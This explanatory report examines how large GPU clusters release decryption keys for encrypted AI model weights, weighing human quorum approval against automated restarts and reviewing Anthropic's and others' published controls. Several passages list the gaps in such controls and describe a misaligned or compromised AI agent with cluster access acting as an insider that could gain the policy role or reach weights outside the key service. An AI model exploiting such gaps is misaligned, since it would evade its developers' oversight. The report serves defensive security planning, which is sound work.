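# Human Approval and Automated Release of Model Decryption Keys in Large GPU Clusters

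## What does a GPU server need before it can run an encrypted model, and who can allow it?

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware without its owner's safeguards, so AI developers store the weights in encrypted files. A server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models, needs a decryption key before it can use the encrypted files. A system must release that key, and a person or written rule must allow the release. Developers can require several people to approve it, which protects against a lone thief or a single stolen password. But machines in large clusters start and restart at all hours, often when nobody is available to give approval.

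### Two keys and one server

Encrypted storage of this kind usually has two layers of keys. A data key (DEK in product manuals) encrypts the weight files, and a wrapping key (KEK) encrypts the data key. The wrapping key normally never leaves the key service, which holds wrapping keys and controls who can have a data key unlocked. According to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, the manual for one such service, the owner generates a data key locally, encrypts the files with it, has the service wrap the data key, and stores the wrapped copy near the files. To read the files later, the owner sends the wrapped copy back and the service unwraps it.

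The second key is needed because the size of model weights makes it impractical for the service to decrypt them itself. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so decrypting it would take some 244,000 requests. The largest models of mid-2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. With a data key, the service handles only the 32-byte key.

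*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for encrypted models. Each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) has its own data key, and one master key encrypts all the data keys. The file's header stays readable so that ordinary loading software can locate the tensors, and it carries a digital signature to protect against tampering. The header also contains the conditions under which a key service may release the master key. An owner could put such a file on a public download site, because a copy is useless without the key. The design assumes a trustworthy key service and does not cover how to protect it, which is reasonable for a file format but leaves the difficult part of the problem to the key service.

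After a cluster's scheduling software switches on a server, it assigns the server a model to serve. A loading program copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage. The server can't use the weights until the data key is unwrapped, so the program sends the wrapped key to the key service, along with evidence of what software the server is running. The service checks both against its release policy, the written rule that automatically determines which machines receive which key. If the request passes, the service performs a key release, which means it unwraps the data key and returns it over a protected channel. The server then decrypts the weights, loads them into GPU memory and starts answering users.

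NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of its reference design for running other companies' models, divides this process into twelve steps. People make most of their decisions in the first steps, well before the server is turned on, when the model's owner signs the software, encrypts the model and writes the policy.

The key service cannot take back a data key once a server has it, so any check has to happen before the service releases the key. A server loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so it usually has to request the key again after an ordinary restart.

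### Why the weights have to be readable somewhere

A model produces its output by multiplying numbers derived from the user's input by its weights, billions of times. The GPU needs the unencrypted values to do this. Homomorphic encryption could remove that need by computing on encrypted numbers directly, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

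Computing on encrypted data has become faster since. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) using eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and got the first token of the answer after 43 seconds. A single B200 does the same work unencrypted in 0.02 seconds, so the encrypted run used roughly 17,000 times as much GPU time across its eight chips. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that takes about six minutes for an input of the same length on a single H100, an older chip.

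A second obstacle, besides speed, is that Cerium encrypts the user's question but leaves the weights in plain form on the server. A thousandfold speedup would greatly help users' privacy, but it would not keep the weights from whoever controls the server. For now, a working cluster contains readable weights, and the owner can control only where they are readable.

A trusted execution environment is one answer. The hardware isolates an area of the machine so that even the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read its memory. The operating system's kernel has no access, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to inspect it. Intel and AMD build such environments into their server processors, and NVIDIA builds them into some of its GPUs. The weights need protection on both because they travel from the processor to the GPU. The protection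 is incomplete, since NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use.

Attestation lets a key service check remotely what a machine has loaded. As the machine starts, it records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its software and settings. Changing a single byte changes the hash. The hardware then signs the measurements. In NVIDIA's GPUs, the signing key is fused into the chip at manufacture, and no software can read it. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. A match means that the machine runs approved software, which may still have vulnerabilities.

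### Four jobs that all go by the name of approval

Companies can mean quite different things when they say that people approve access to their weights. The table lists four separate roles and the damage that a person, or an intruder, could do with each one alone.

| Role | What it involves | Damage from this role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a single request | Saying yes or no when one machine requests a key | One bad release, if no second approval is necessary |
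| Approving the release policy | Setting which software and machines may receive which key | Every later release that fits the altered rule |
| Holding a key share | Keeping one of several pieces of a key | None, as long as the key needs more than one piece |
| Carrying out the release | Unwrapping the data key and sending it | Release of any key the service can unwrap, whatever the others decided |

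NVIDIA's design gives some of these roles to different organisations. The model's owner defines the release policy, a key-release authority enforces it and keeps the audit record, and a platform operator runs the machines without access to keys or readable weights. An automated scheduler can start a workload and recover it after a failure without being able to read the model. The separation of roles is optional, because NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* also allows the owner to run the key-release service itself. One company's administrators may then both write the release policy and enforce it.

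Of the four, the policy role is the easiest to underrate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with permission to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, even if the policy is correct today. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a manual page for a key service, shows how little editing this can take. The service comes with a "Restricted" profile that enforces access rules and a "Permissive" profile that allows every request. If a company selects "Permissive", any program in the cluster that can reach the service can get the key, even if two managers sign off on each deployment.

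### Two out of three, by counting and by arithmetic

A quorum is the minimum number of people, or holders of key shares, needed for an action. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe guard a wrapping key, and at least two of them must agree before it can be used. There are two ways to build this, and they fail differently.

In the first arrangement, the key service holds the whole key. A workflow program notifies all three approvers, records their answers, and calls the unwrap function when a line of code finds that the count has reached 2. Ben cannot bypass this check from his own account, but someone who administers the program can change the 2 to a 1, add a fictitious fourth approver, or call the unwrap function directly, all without Ana or Chloe. The cloud company that hosts the service may be able to do the same. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over an administrator's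 account at Amazon's cloud service, locates the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and grants the account decryption rights with one policy edit. The owner should require the quorum for policy edits too, but some administrator will still maintain the system that counts those approvals.

The second way divides the key itself. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a small example, the key is 7 and numbers wrap around as on a clock with eleven hours, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2. The method picks a random step, here 3, and counts forward from the key. One step gives 10, which goes to Ana. Two steps give 13, which becomes 2 and goes to Ben. Three steps give 16, which becomes 5 and goes to Chloe. Ana and Ben can together work out that the step is 3, because that is the distance from 10 to 2 on this clock, and then go one step back from 10 to get the key, 7. Ana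 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys would lead to her 10 with some step, and she doesn't know which step was used. Real keys use enormously larger numbers, but the reasoning is the same, and an administrator cannot edit the arithmetic to let one person recover the key.

If Ana and Ben bring their shares together on one computer, that computer is still a weak point because it holds the whole wrapping key. Threshold cryptography removes this weakness. Each holder computes with their own share, and the combined result is the unwrapped data key, without anyone reassembling the wrapping key. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project of the US standards agency, describes the purpose as preventing any one operator from becoming a critical point of failure. The field has a long research history, but official standards are some way off, as NIST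 (2026) was still calling for submissions of such schemes in January.

Two holders acting together can defeat the mathematical version, and so can a thief who steals two shares or whoever generated the key and kept a copy. More mundanely, one administrator may manage two of the three computers that store the shares, in which case the key is only as secure as that administrator's password. The shares also don't help after the release, when a complete data key is on the server.

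A share holder does not have to be a person. Three servers that each contribute their share whenever a request carries valid attestation can form a valid quorum without any human approval. The cryptography enforces how many holders must take part, but it does not ensure that any of them reviews the request.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest of the RAND Corporation's five security levels. It calls for authorization by two people, especially for operations that involve protected models or their keys. The draft allows either split cryptographic knowledge or an approval workflow to enforce this. Accepting an approval workflow alone seems lenient, given the attackers the standard is meant to stop.

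### Whom the controls are meant to stop

The simplest adversary is an outsider with one stolen account. Requiring a second approver stops this attacker if the account belongs to an ordinary engineer or an approver. If it belongs to an administrator of the key service, a quorum enforced by software may not stop them.

A single employee already has a real account, knows which requests look normal, and can write a plausible reason for one that does not. Either kind of quorum helps, provided that the employee does not maintain it and the second approver reads the requests.

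A cloud administrator controls the physical host, its storage and its network, and can read an unprotected server's memory after a key is legitimately released. Approval workflows do little to prevent this, so trusted execution environments are used to protect the memory. They don't remove the risk if the same cloud company also runs the key service, because the company might then unwrap the data key without accessing the server.

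State-backed groups can do all of the above at once. Thiergart and colleagues describe operations that can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery and break into buildings, with resources comparable to a thousand experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. A quorum of two mainly raises the number of people such a group must recruit or deceive.

The last adversary is an AI agent with legitimate access to the cluster, for example one that launches training jobs or repairs failed servers. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such models. Like the employee, an agent holds real credentials, but it can file requests at any hour and in any quantity. Its edit permissions matter more than the requests it can make, because an agent whose repair work includes updating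 the list of approved measurements has the policy role, even if no one meant to assign it.

### Why approval and automation conflict

None of these adversaries has to break the encryption, because each can try to obtain a key release that looks legitimate. That makes a human check attractive. But the check is only useful before the key is released, and the cluster needs the key moments after a machine starts.

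Suppose a power fault restarts 500 servers at 3 a.m., and each needs two human approvals. At one minute each, the 1,000 approvals would take nearly 17 hours of staff time while very expensive hardware sits idle, and hardly anyone would still be reading the requests by the end. If the company instead releases the keys automatically under a set policy, the servers return to service quickly, but nobody reviews any of the 500 requests.

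For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected until somebody needs to decrypt the weights, then connecting it either by hand or automatically. Connecting it by hand means the servers must wait until a person is available. Automatic connection avoids that wait, but it gives control over the connection to anyone who can change the program that makes it.

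## How often do training jobs and inference fleets ask for keys?

We can estimate the number of key releases from companies' published records of failures and restarts by working out which of these events would make a server request a key.

### How often training stops

Large training jobs stop easily because each GPU computes part of a step and then waits for the others, so one failed GPU can halt thousands of working ones. The job then restarts from its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

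*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the usual reference, reports that Meta's training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected. Software handled nearly all of them, and people had to do significant manual work only three times. If every restart had required human approval, people would have had to give it more than eight times a day on average.

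More recent jobs have stopped at broadly similar rates. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, one with 175 incidents in three months and the other with 125 in a single month. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 103 recoveries in 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs.

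| Record | GPUs | Stops or failures a day | Per 1,000 GPUs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 8.6 | 0.53 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 9,600 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 9,600 | 4.2 | 0.43 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 9.2 | 0.29 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | 4.7 | 0.77 |
| Lablup | 504 | 0.3 | 0.61 |

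The counts are not fully comparable. For instance, ByteDance's counts include restarts to change the training code, and Lablup's include machines that had only slowed down. The row for Salpekar and colleagues assumes eight GPUs per server.

Very large jobs may fail more often than these rates suggest. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but scaling up their 32,000-GPU rate in proportion would mean one about every 50 minutes.

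One failure can also cause several restarts. Lablup's cluster retried failed jobs automatically, with a median of 11 minutes between attempts. Twelve chains of retries contained 73 attempts, and only four chains succeeded. If each attempt needed its own approval, approvers would get about six requests per chain, mostly for restarts that fail.

### How often inference replicas start

An inference fleet runs many copies of a trained model, called replicas, each on one or more GPUs. Replicas work separately, so losing one does not stop the others. New replicas start when demand grows, when the software changes, or when a machine fails or is reassigned to another user.

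The last of these can be the most frequent. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta fleets that analyse posts and live video. Engineers resized two of these fleets only nine times in three months, but one of the two ran on a shared pool of machines and lost replicas to it 4,163 times in 16 days. With about 300 replicas in the fleet, that is 0.9 losses per replica per day, and each replacement would need a key.

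Hardly any requests timed out as a result, because no user is waiting for the answers and Meta's requests can sit in a queue. The queue also reduces the number of replicas that have to start. In the busiest hour, one of the models received 4.0 times its average load. Without a queue, Meta would have needed at least 99 GPUs to serve that hour instead of 25. Each GPU ran its own replica of this model, so the sharpest one-hour rise would have required at least 74 extra GPUs and as many key releases. A chat service can't make its users wait for hours, so it has to start more replicas or keep spare ones running.

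Small services can start machines less often by shutting them down gradually. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a service with one to eight machines that waits 20 minutes between reductions, which avoids switching a machine off just before it is needed again.

Reclaimable cloud machines can make key requests more frequent, because interrupted jobs have to restart. Amazon's "Spot" machines cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but Amazon can take them back with two minutes' warning. *Argus* (2026) gives the chance of losing at least one of N machines in a given period as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance for each machine. If p is 5%, a job on 16 machines has a 56% chance of an interruption. *GFS* (2025) reports that the eviction rate for reclaimable tasks at one production GPU cluster reached 93.5% in the worst week.

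When no person is involved, the median time to get a new replica ready was 136 seconds for one of Meta's models and 159 seconds for another. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar time, 119 seconds, for replacing an inference server used during training.

### Which events need a new release

Most training restarts leave most of the servers switched on, so the number of key releases depends on where each server keeps its key. If the training program holds the key in memory, the key disappears when the program ends, and every server in the job has to request it again. If a small separate program on the server holds the key, the training program can restart without a new release.

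*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the weights in GPU memory when a training program crashes. A separate process owns that memory, and a standby training program attaches to it after the crash, so the restart needs neither the checkpoint nor its key. This weakens security because the weights outlive the program for which the key service released the key, and the next program on that server can get them without another check.

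Whether a server needs a new key release after a failure depends on the repair. According to Lablup, restarting the program is enough after a contained memory error, most errors in the links between GPUs require a GPU reset, and a GPU that has dropped off the server's internal connection requires a reboot. A GPU reset clears the GPU's memory, but a key in the main processor's memory can survive it. A reboot clears both, so the server needs a new release even though the hardware is the same. Kernel faults and system reboots made up 11.4% of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted.

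Kim and colleagues cite two figures for how often a job can continue on the same hardware after a failure, 22.7% across 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs. Part of the gap may come from policy. ByteDance's system removes suspect machines quickly instead of finding the exact fault, and it sometimes removes a group of eight when only one or two are faulty. Each healthy machine it removes adds a key release for the replacement.

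A replacement server always needs a key, but it could get one in advance. ByteDance keeps tested spare machines on standby, four of them for a job on 1,024 machines. An owner could release the key to such spares during office hours, before anything fails. The drawback is that a few idle machines would hold a key they may never use.

Code changes are harder to classify. During ByteDance's one-month job, engineers changed the training code or data 31 times, about once a day, without replacing the machines. A server may keep its key through such a change, but its software may no longer match the measurements that the key service checked. A strict policy would require someone to add the new measurements to the approved list before a fresh attestation and a new key release.

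A server needs a key released to it only when it reads a checkpoint. To write one, it can encrypt the checkpoint with a new data key, encrypt that key with a public key, and then delete its unencrypted copy of the data key. The public key need not be secret, because only the matching private key, which stays in the key service, can recover the data key. Lablup recorded 406 bursts of checkpoint writing and 20 loads after restarts, so about 95% of these operations could have gone ahead without a key release. The server should sign what it writes, since otherwise anyone with the public key could plant a false checkpoint.

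Some servers get the weights without a key. In the design by Salpekar and colleagues, a recovering group of servers copies the current model directly from the memory of healthy ones. During part of Beam's training, inference servers pulled new weights from the memory of the training servers. The key service is not involved in these transfers, so unless the sending server checks the receiver's attestation, a machine that the release policy would have refused can still obtain the weights. This gap seems easy to miss because the key service's log would look normal.

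Time limits on access add more requests. In the Beam run, the credentials that identified the job to cluster services expired partway through and crashed it. The team's fix, automatic retries, missed the scheduled software release, so they had to add it during the run. A key that needs regular renewal could stop a job in the same way.

### An example fleet

A hypothetical company has one training job that runs on 2,048 eight-GPU servers and restarts 8 times a day, and 500 inference replicas that each start 4 times a day. The training job is the same size as Llama 3's and stops about as often. Four starts a day per replica is well above the 0.9 that reclaimed machines caused at Meta, which leaves room for starts caused by daily changes in demand and by software updates.

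If every start needs a release, the training job needs 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 releases a day. (The job also has 16,384 GPUs, but the match is a coincidence.) The replicas need another 2,000, for a total of 18,384. If three people have to approve each release, that makes 55,152 approvals a day. At one minute each, they would take about 115 people working eight hours.

If servers keep their keys through a restart and the company replaces one server at each restart, training needs 8 releases a day and the total falls to 2,008, nearly all of them for inference. The worst days would exceed this average. Several power events made the entire Beam fleet unusable, and after such an event the example job would need all 2,048 releases at once.

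Reducing the number of releases saves the approvers a lot of work, but it does not get the job running sooner, because a job on 2,048 servers has to wait even if only one of them lacks the key.

### How long the approvers take

Suppose a restart needs k approvals from a group of n people who all get the request at the same moment, and one set of approvals covers every server in the job. Suppose also that people's response times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean m, so someone who has not yet answered is as likely to answer in the next minute as they were in the first.

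With n people who might answer, the first answer takes m/n on average. That leaves n − 1 people, so the next answer takes a further m/(n − 1), and so on until the last one needed. The expected wait is therefore:

m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

If five people each take 10 minutes on average to approve a request, the average wait for three approvals is 2 + 2.5 + 3.3 = 7.8 minutes. During each wait, the example job's 16,384 GPUs lose about 2,140 GPU-hours. With 8 restarts a day, the daily loss is about 17,100 GPU-hours, or 4.4% of the job's capacity, which is equivalent to leaving 713 GPUs switched off permanently.

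Approval is faster when more people can give it. Getting three approvals from a group of ten takes 3.4 minutes, while getting all five from a group of five takes 22.8 minutes. Getting two from a group of three takes 8.3 minutes, slightly longer than getting three from a group of five. Companies that need fast approval therefore have a reason to appoint many approvers, but this also gives an attacker more people to recruit or deceive.

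Some of the wait for approval can overlap with other work. Beam's median recovery took 9.7 minutes, including 5.5 to detect the failure, stop the job and reschedule it, and approvers could answer during part of that time. ByteDance's system leaves less time for overlap because, once it has located the fault, it resolves most kinds of failure in under two minutes on average. A Meta inference replica that normally starts in 136 seconds would need about ten minutes if it had to wait for approval first. If a reclaimable machine gave a two-minute warning, three of the five approvers would answer before the deadline in only about 4% of cases.

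Changing how the job recovers may help more than speeding up approvals. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of servers and restart only the affected group while the others keep training. If the example job had eight such groups, each wait for approval would idle 2,048 GPUs instead of 16,384, and the daily loss would fall to about 2,100 GPU-hours.

### Nights and shared outages

Even if the assumptions hold, about 2% of waits exceed 20 minutes, and the example job would have such a wait roughly once every six days. The assumptions are too optimistic, because someone who has been silent for half an hour is probably asleep or away, and is less likely to answer in the next minute than at the start.

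If two of the five approvers are asleep, the other three must all answer, and the expected wait rises from 7.8 to 18.3 minutes. If nobody answers for eight hours each night, a single failure in that time stops the job until morning. The example job fails every three hours on average, so if failures come at random, it would run for about 2.8 of the eight hours and sit idle for the other 5.2. It would lose about 85,000 GPU-hours a night, five times what it loses in a full day when approvers answer promptly. Having approvers in several time zones would prevent these long overnight stops, provided that enough of them are awake at any hour.

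Lablup's records suggest that human involvement lengthens downtime. The median was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, but the sample is small, and people may have been left with the harder failures.

Shared outages also break the assumption that approvers respond independently. A power or network fault that stops the cluster can also disable the program that sends approval requests or the sign-in system that approvers use. Some approvers may be busy repairing the fault. When power returns, the training job and all 500 replicas request keys at the same time, possibly while the key service is still restarting.

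## Who needs a second person's approval today, and who does not?

Anthropic employees need a colleague's approval to access model weights, a rule the company has described several times since 2023. It has published much less about the programs that load weights onto servers, although a single power fault can cause thousands of servers to request keys without any employee initiating the requests.

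### How an employee gets access

The rule goes back to Anthropic's July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, which proposed that nobody should have standing access to production-critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Large technology companies already worked this way, and Anthropic argued that small AI labs could do the same.

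Anthropic had automated the procedure by May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter tier of protection. An employee who needs the weights first authenticates with a physical security key, a small hardware device, and then gives a justification. A second party must authorize the request at the time it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

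A thief who has only a password fails at the first step. The justification gives the second party something to judge. Because the approval comes at the time of the request, employees can't collect approvals in advance, and an intruder who has taken over one account still needs another person's approval. Automatic expiry leaves fewer open permissions to steal and, Anthropic adds, less to monitor.

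Anthropic does not say how long the period is or who can be the second party. It calls the step "peer review", which suggests that an ordinary colleague can approve a request. If so, two members of one team could routinely approve each other's requests. Software probably counts the approvals, so its administrators may be able to bypass the count. None of this is unusual. When it announced the new tier, Anthropic presented two-party authorization as a best practice from other security-conscious organisations and as one of more than 100 controls.

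Getting approval from any one of several colleagues takes about 2 minutes on average with the five approvers in the earlier example, which is short enough for a researcher to wait. If one approval covered all 2,048 servers, the example training job would lose about 546 GPU-hours at each restart, adding up to 1.1% of its capacity over a day. If each of the fleet's 18,384 daily starts needed its own approval, and each took one minute of an approver's time, the approvers would spend about 306 hours a day on them.

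Besides the extra staffing, applying this procedure to servers would require someone to use a security key and write a reason for every start, even when a server restarts at 3 a.m. and nobody is there. Anthropic serves Claude around the clock on several companies' machines, so it almost certainly has a different procedure for programs than for people.

### What the later reports add and leave out

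The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten notable controls on weight security. The second, approval by another employee, now covers "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, and is the only one with a redaction. According to a footnote, Anthropic removed some content for public safety. The missing text could be a technical detail or an exception for automated services, and an outsider can't tell which.

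Some exceptions existed in 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but it did not say which controls it meant.

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, again lists ten controls, including two-party approval for weight access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the approval rule is among them. In February, they could see that Anthropic was withholding something about that rule.

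Anthropic has a fair reason to redact, since a thief could use a list of exceptions to decide where to start. But it could state whether unattended services are exempt from two-party approval without revealing much, because any competent attacker will already assume they are.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists model weight security among the "blocking interventions" in its appendix on monitoring internal use of AI models. Weight controls therefore have the second purpose of restraining the company's own models. A rule for employees helps with this only if a model cannot reach the weights through a program the rule does not cover.

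In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on October 19, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It has added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres because it is building its own data centres. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

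Such records could cover programs as well as people, whereas the approval rule does not clearly cover programs. However, the records mostly help after a key has been released, too late to prevent it.

The roadmap is redacted too, but all full-time employees receive the full version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company. The redactions therefore hide the plans from outsiders but not from an employee considering theft.

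### Which insiders the standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard promises protection against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access to them, including a new engineer with permission to make such a request.

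Oddly, then, the employees who can use two-party approval are the same ones the standard does not promise to protect against. The procedure still hinders a dishonest employee and leaves a record. But Anthropic claims a narrower benefit, that the compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the weights. That benefit mainly concerns an outsider with a stolen account.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). That month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections and widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called the revision minor, which is hard to accept for a change that excluded everyone with routine access to the relevant systems.

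Anthropic explained in its February risk report that stopping such insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added in its August report that no frontier AI developer currently meets that standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends something much stricter for the industry as a whole. Once AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with maximal access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Anthropic does not commit to this unilaterally, because it thinks the overall risk depends on what its competitors do.

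A second approver alone would not meet that recommendation, because a chief executive can pressure an approver and a privileged engineer may maintain the approval software.

### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Much of Anthropic's computing takes place in other companies' data centres. In February 2026 it offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some employees of a cloud company can physically reach the machines it hosts, and they don't need Anthropic's approval to enter the data centre.

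One critic has argued publicly that Anthropic is probably not meeting its own standard, which promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. If that includes a team at a company that hosts the weights, Anthropic has to protect the weights from people who control the building and the hardware, and the critic doubts that it can.

An Anthropic employee replied that the standard does cover staff at partner companies who have physical access to machines but no authorized access to weights. The employee thought Anthropic was highly protected against these staff, broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard. The employee cautioned that this was a personal impression, formed without knowing every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and that the decision belonged to others.

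The standard's wording allows both readings. It defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests that a cloud company's technician is an outsider. The standard would then cover the technician as a possible member of an espionage team. But the definition depends on access to "systems that process model weights", which a technician who maintains the servers has permanently. On that reading, the technician is a sophisticated insider, and the standard offers no protection against the technician.

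The critic has the stronger argument, at least about the text. One employee's interpretation does not bind the company, and how the text is read determines whether a large group of people is covered. The reply also does not settle the harder case of a cloud company that runs both the key service and the servers.

Trusted execution environments would only partly solve the problem, because NVIDIA's design does not cover physical attacks. Anthropic seems to expect the problem to get harder. According to ai.rud.is, the August report says weights are becoming harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is at providers with uneven security maturity.

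### What Anthropic discloses about programs

Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own. These include "access approval controls for model deployments", which is the closest Anthropic comes to a published rule for automated loading.

The phrase leaves open whether a person approves each deployment or a program does so under a fixed rule. "Deployment" might mean the launch of a new model version, which happens every few weeks or months, or the start of each replica, which happens 2,000 times a day in the example fleet. Anthropic also does not specify whether two people must approve, or whether the approvers would work for Anthropic or the host.

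Anthropic's earlier, non-binding plan for its ASL-3 protections, published in October 2024, gives a better idea of how the company may deal with programs. Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights by combining multi-party authorization with mandatory code review for production software. It also planned to have the security team review infrastructure changes and to provide research tools that give employees no direct access to the weights.

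These measures suggest that a person who wants direct access needs another person's approval, while a program gets access through human review of its code, after which it can load weights as often as necessary without further approval. That would explain how Anthropic can have both strict approval for employees and fast restarts for servers, but this is an inference, since Anthropic has not described the arrangement this way.

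If the inference is right, the reviewers of that code have the policy role. A reviewer who misses a malicious line in a loading program exposes the weights every time the program starts until somebody notices, whereas a colleague who wrongly approves an employee's request exposes them for a limited period.

In 2025, Anthropic strengthened code review in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. It required additional reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes, and designated owners for critical parts. Claude helped review routine changes. Anthropic did not specify which changes need additional reviews, or whether they include changes to the programs that load weights.

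The ten controls in the February report give another way to compare the two cases. The right-hand column below is an inference from Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Control | Effect on a program that runs with nobody present |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows any large transfer |
| Approval by a second employee | Unclear, since the description concerns employees |
| Only approved software may run | None on servers, since it covers employee devices |
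| Hardware security keys | None, since a person has to use the key |
| Only approved devices may sign in | Unclear for servers |
| Restricted storage locations | Blocks copies to outside storage |
| Hourly re-authentication | Little, if the program can renew its own access |
| Separated networks | Limits which systems it can reach |
| Central monitoring | May reveal unusual behaviour |
| Only approved network locations | None if the program runs inside one |

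Most of the controls that clearly restrict a program limit where the weights can go after it has loaded them. The most useful is probably the limit on the rate of outgoing data. Anthropic does not publish the rate, but a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and copying it out at 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, during which somebody might notice. The limit works whether a person or a program obtained the key, so it complements a rule that applies only to people well.

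In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. Nobody had to approve each use of the key. According to ai.rud.is, it gave them access to models including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached any weights. A thief could use a stolen credential for a program that loads weights just as easily, unless the key service also checks which machine is using it.

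### Other developers and the standards

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a similar rule, under which several people must approve a person's access to storage that holds sensitive research weights. It also says that OpenAI's key management services give secrets only to authorized users and workloads. Authorized workloads can therefore retrieve secrets by themselves, but OpenAI does not explain how a workload becomes authorized.

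The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set out a series of increasingly strict security levels. One of them would end unilateral access to raw weights for everyone outside the core research team, with exceptions for business needs. The core team would keep the unilateral access that Anthropic's rule removes.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would give only a core research team access to a high-risk model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) sets a goal of preventing theft by motivated non-state actors. Both provisions are compatible with a second approver, but neither requires one.

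Such promises are usually judged against *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. The report defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer can probably stop. Level 3 covers cybercrime groups and insiders, level 4 covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. Despite the shared number, Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes from its scope many of the insiders that RAND's level 3 is meant to stop.

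RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few controlled systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights. A hardened interface can limit what a program takes even when nobody is there to approve the request.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses unattended access more directly. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, it calls for companies to explicitly authorize the software and people that may access unreleased weights, with an audit at least every six months. Software may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory.

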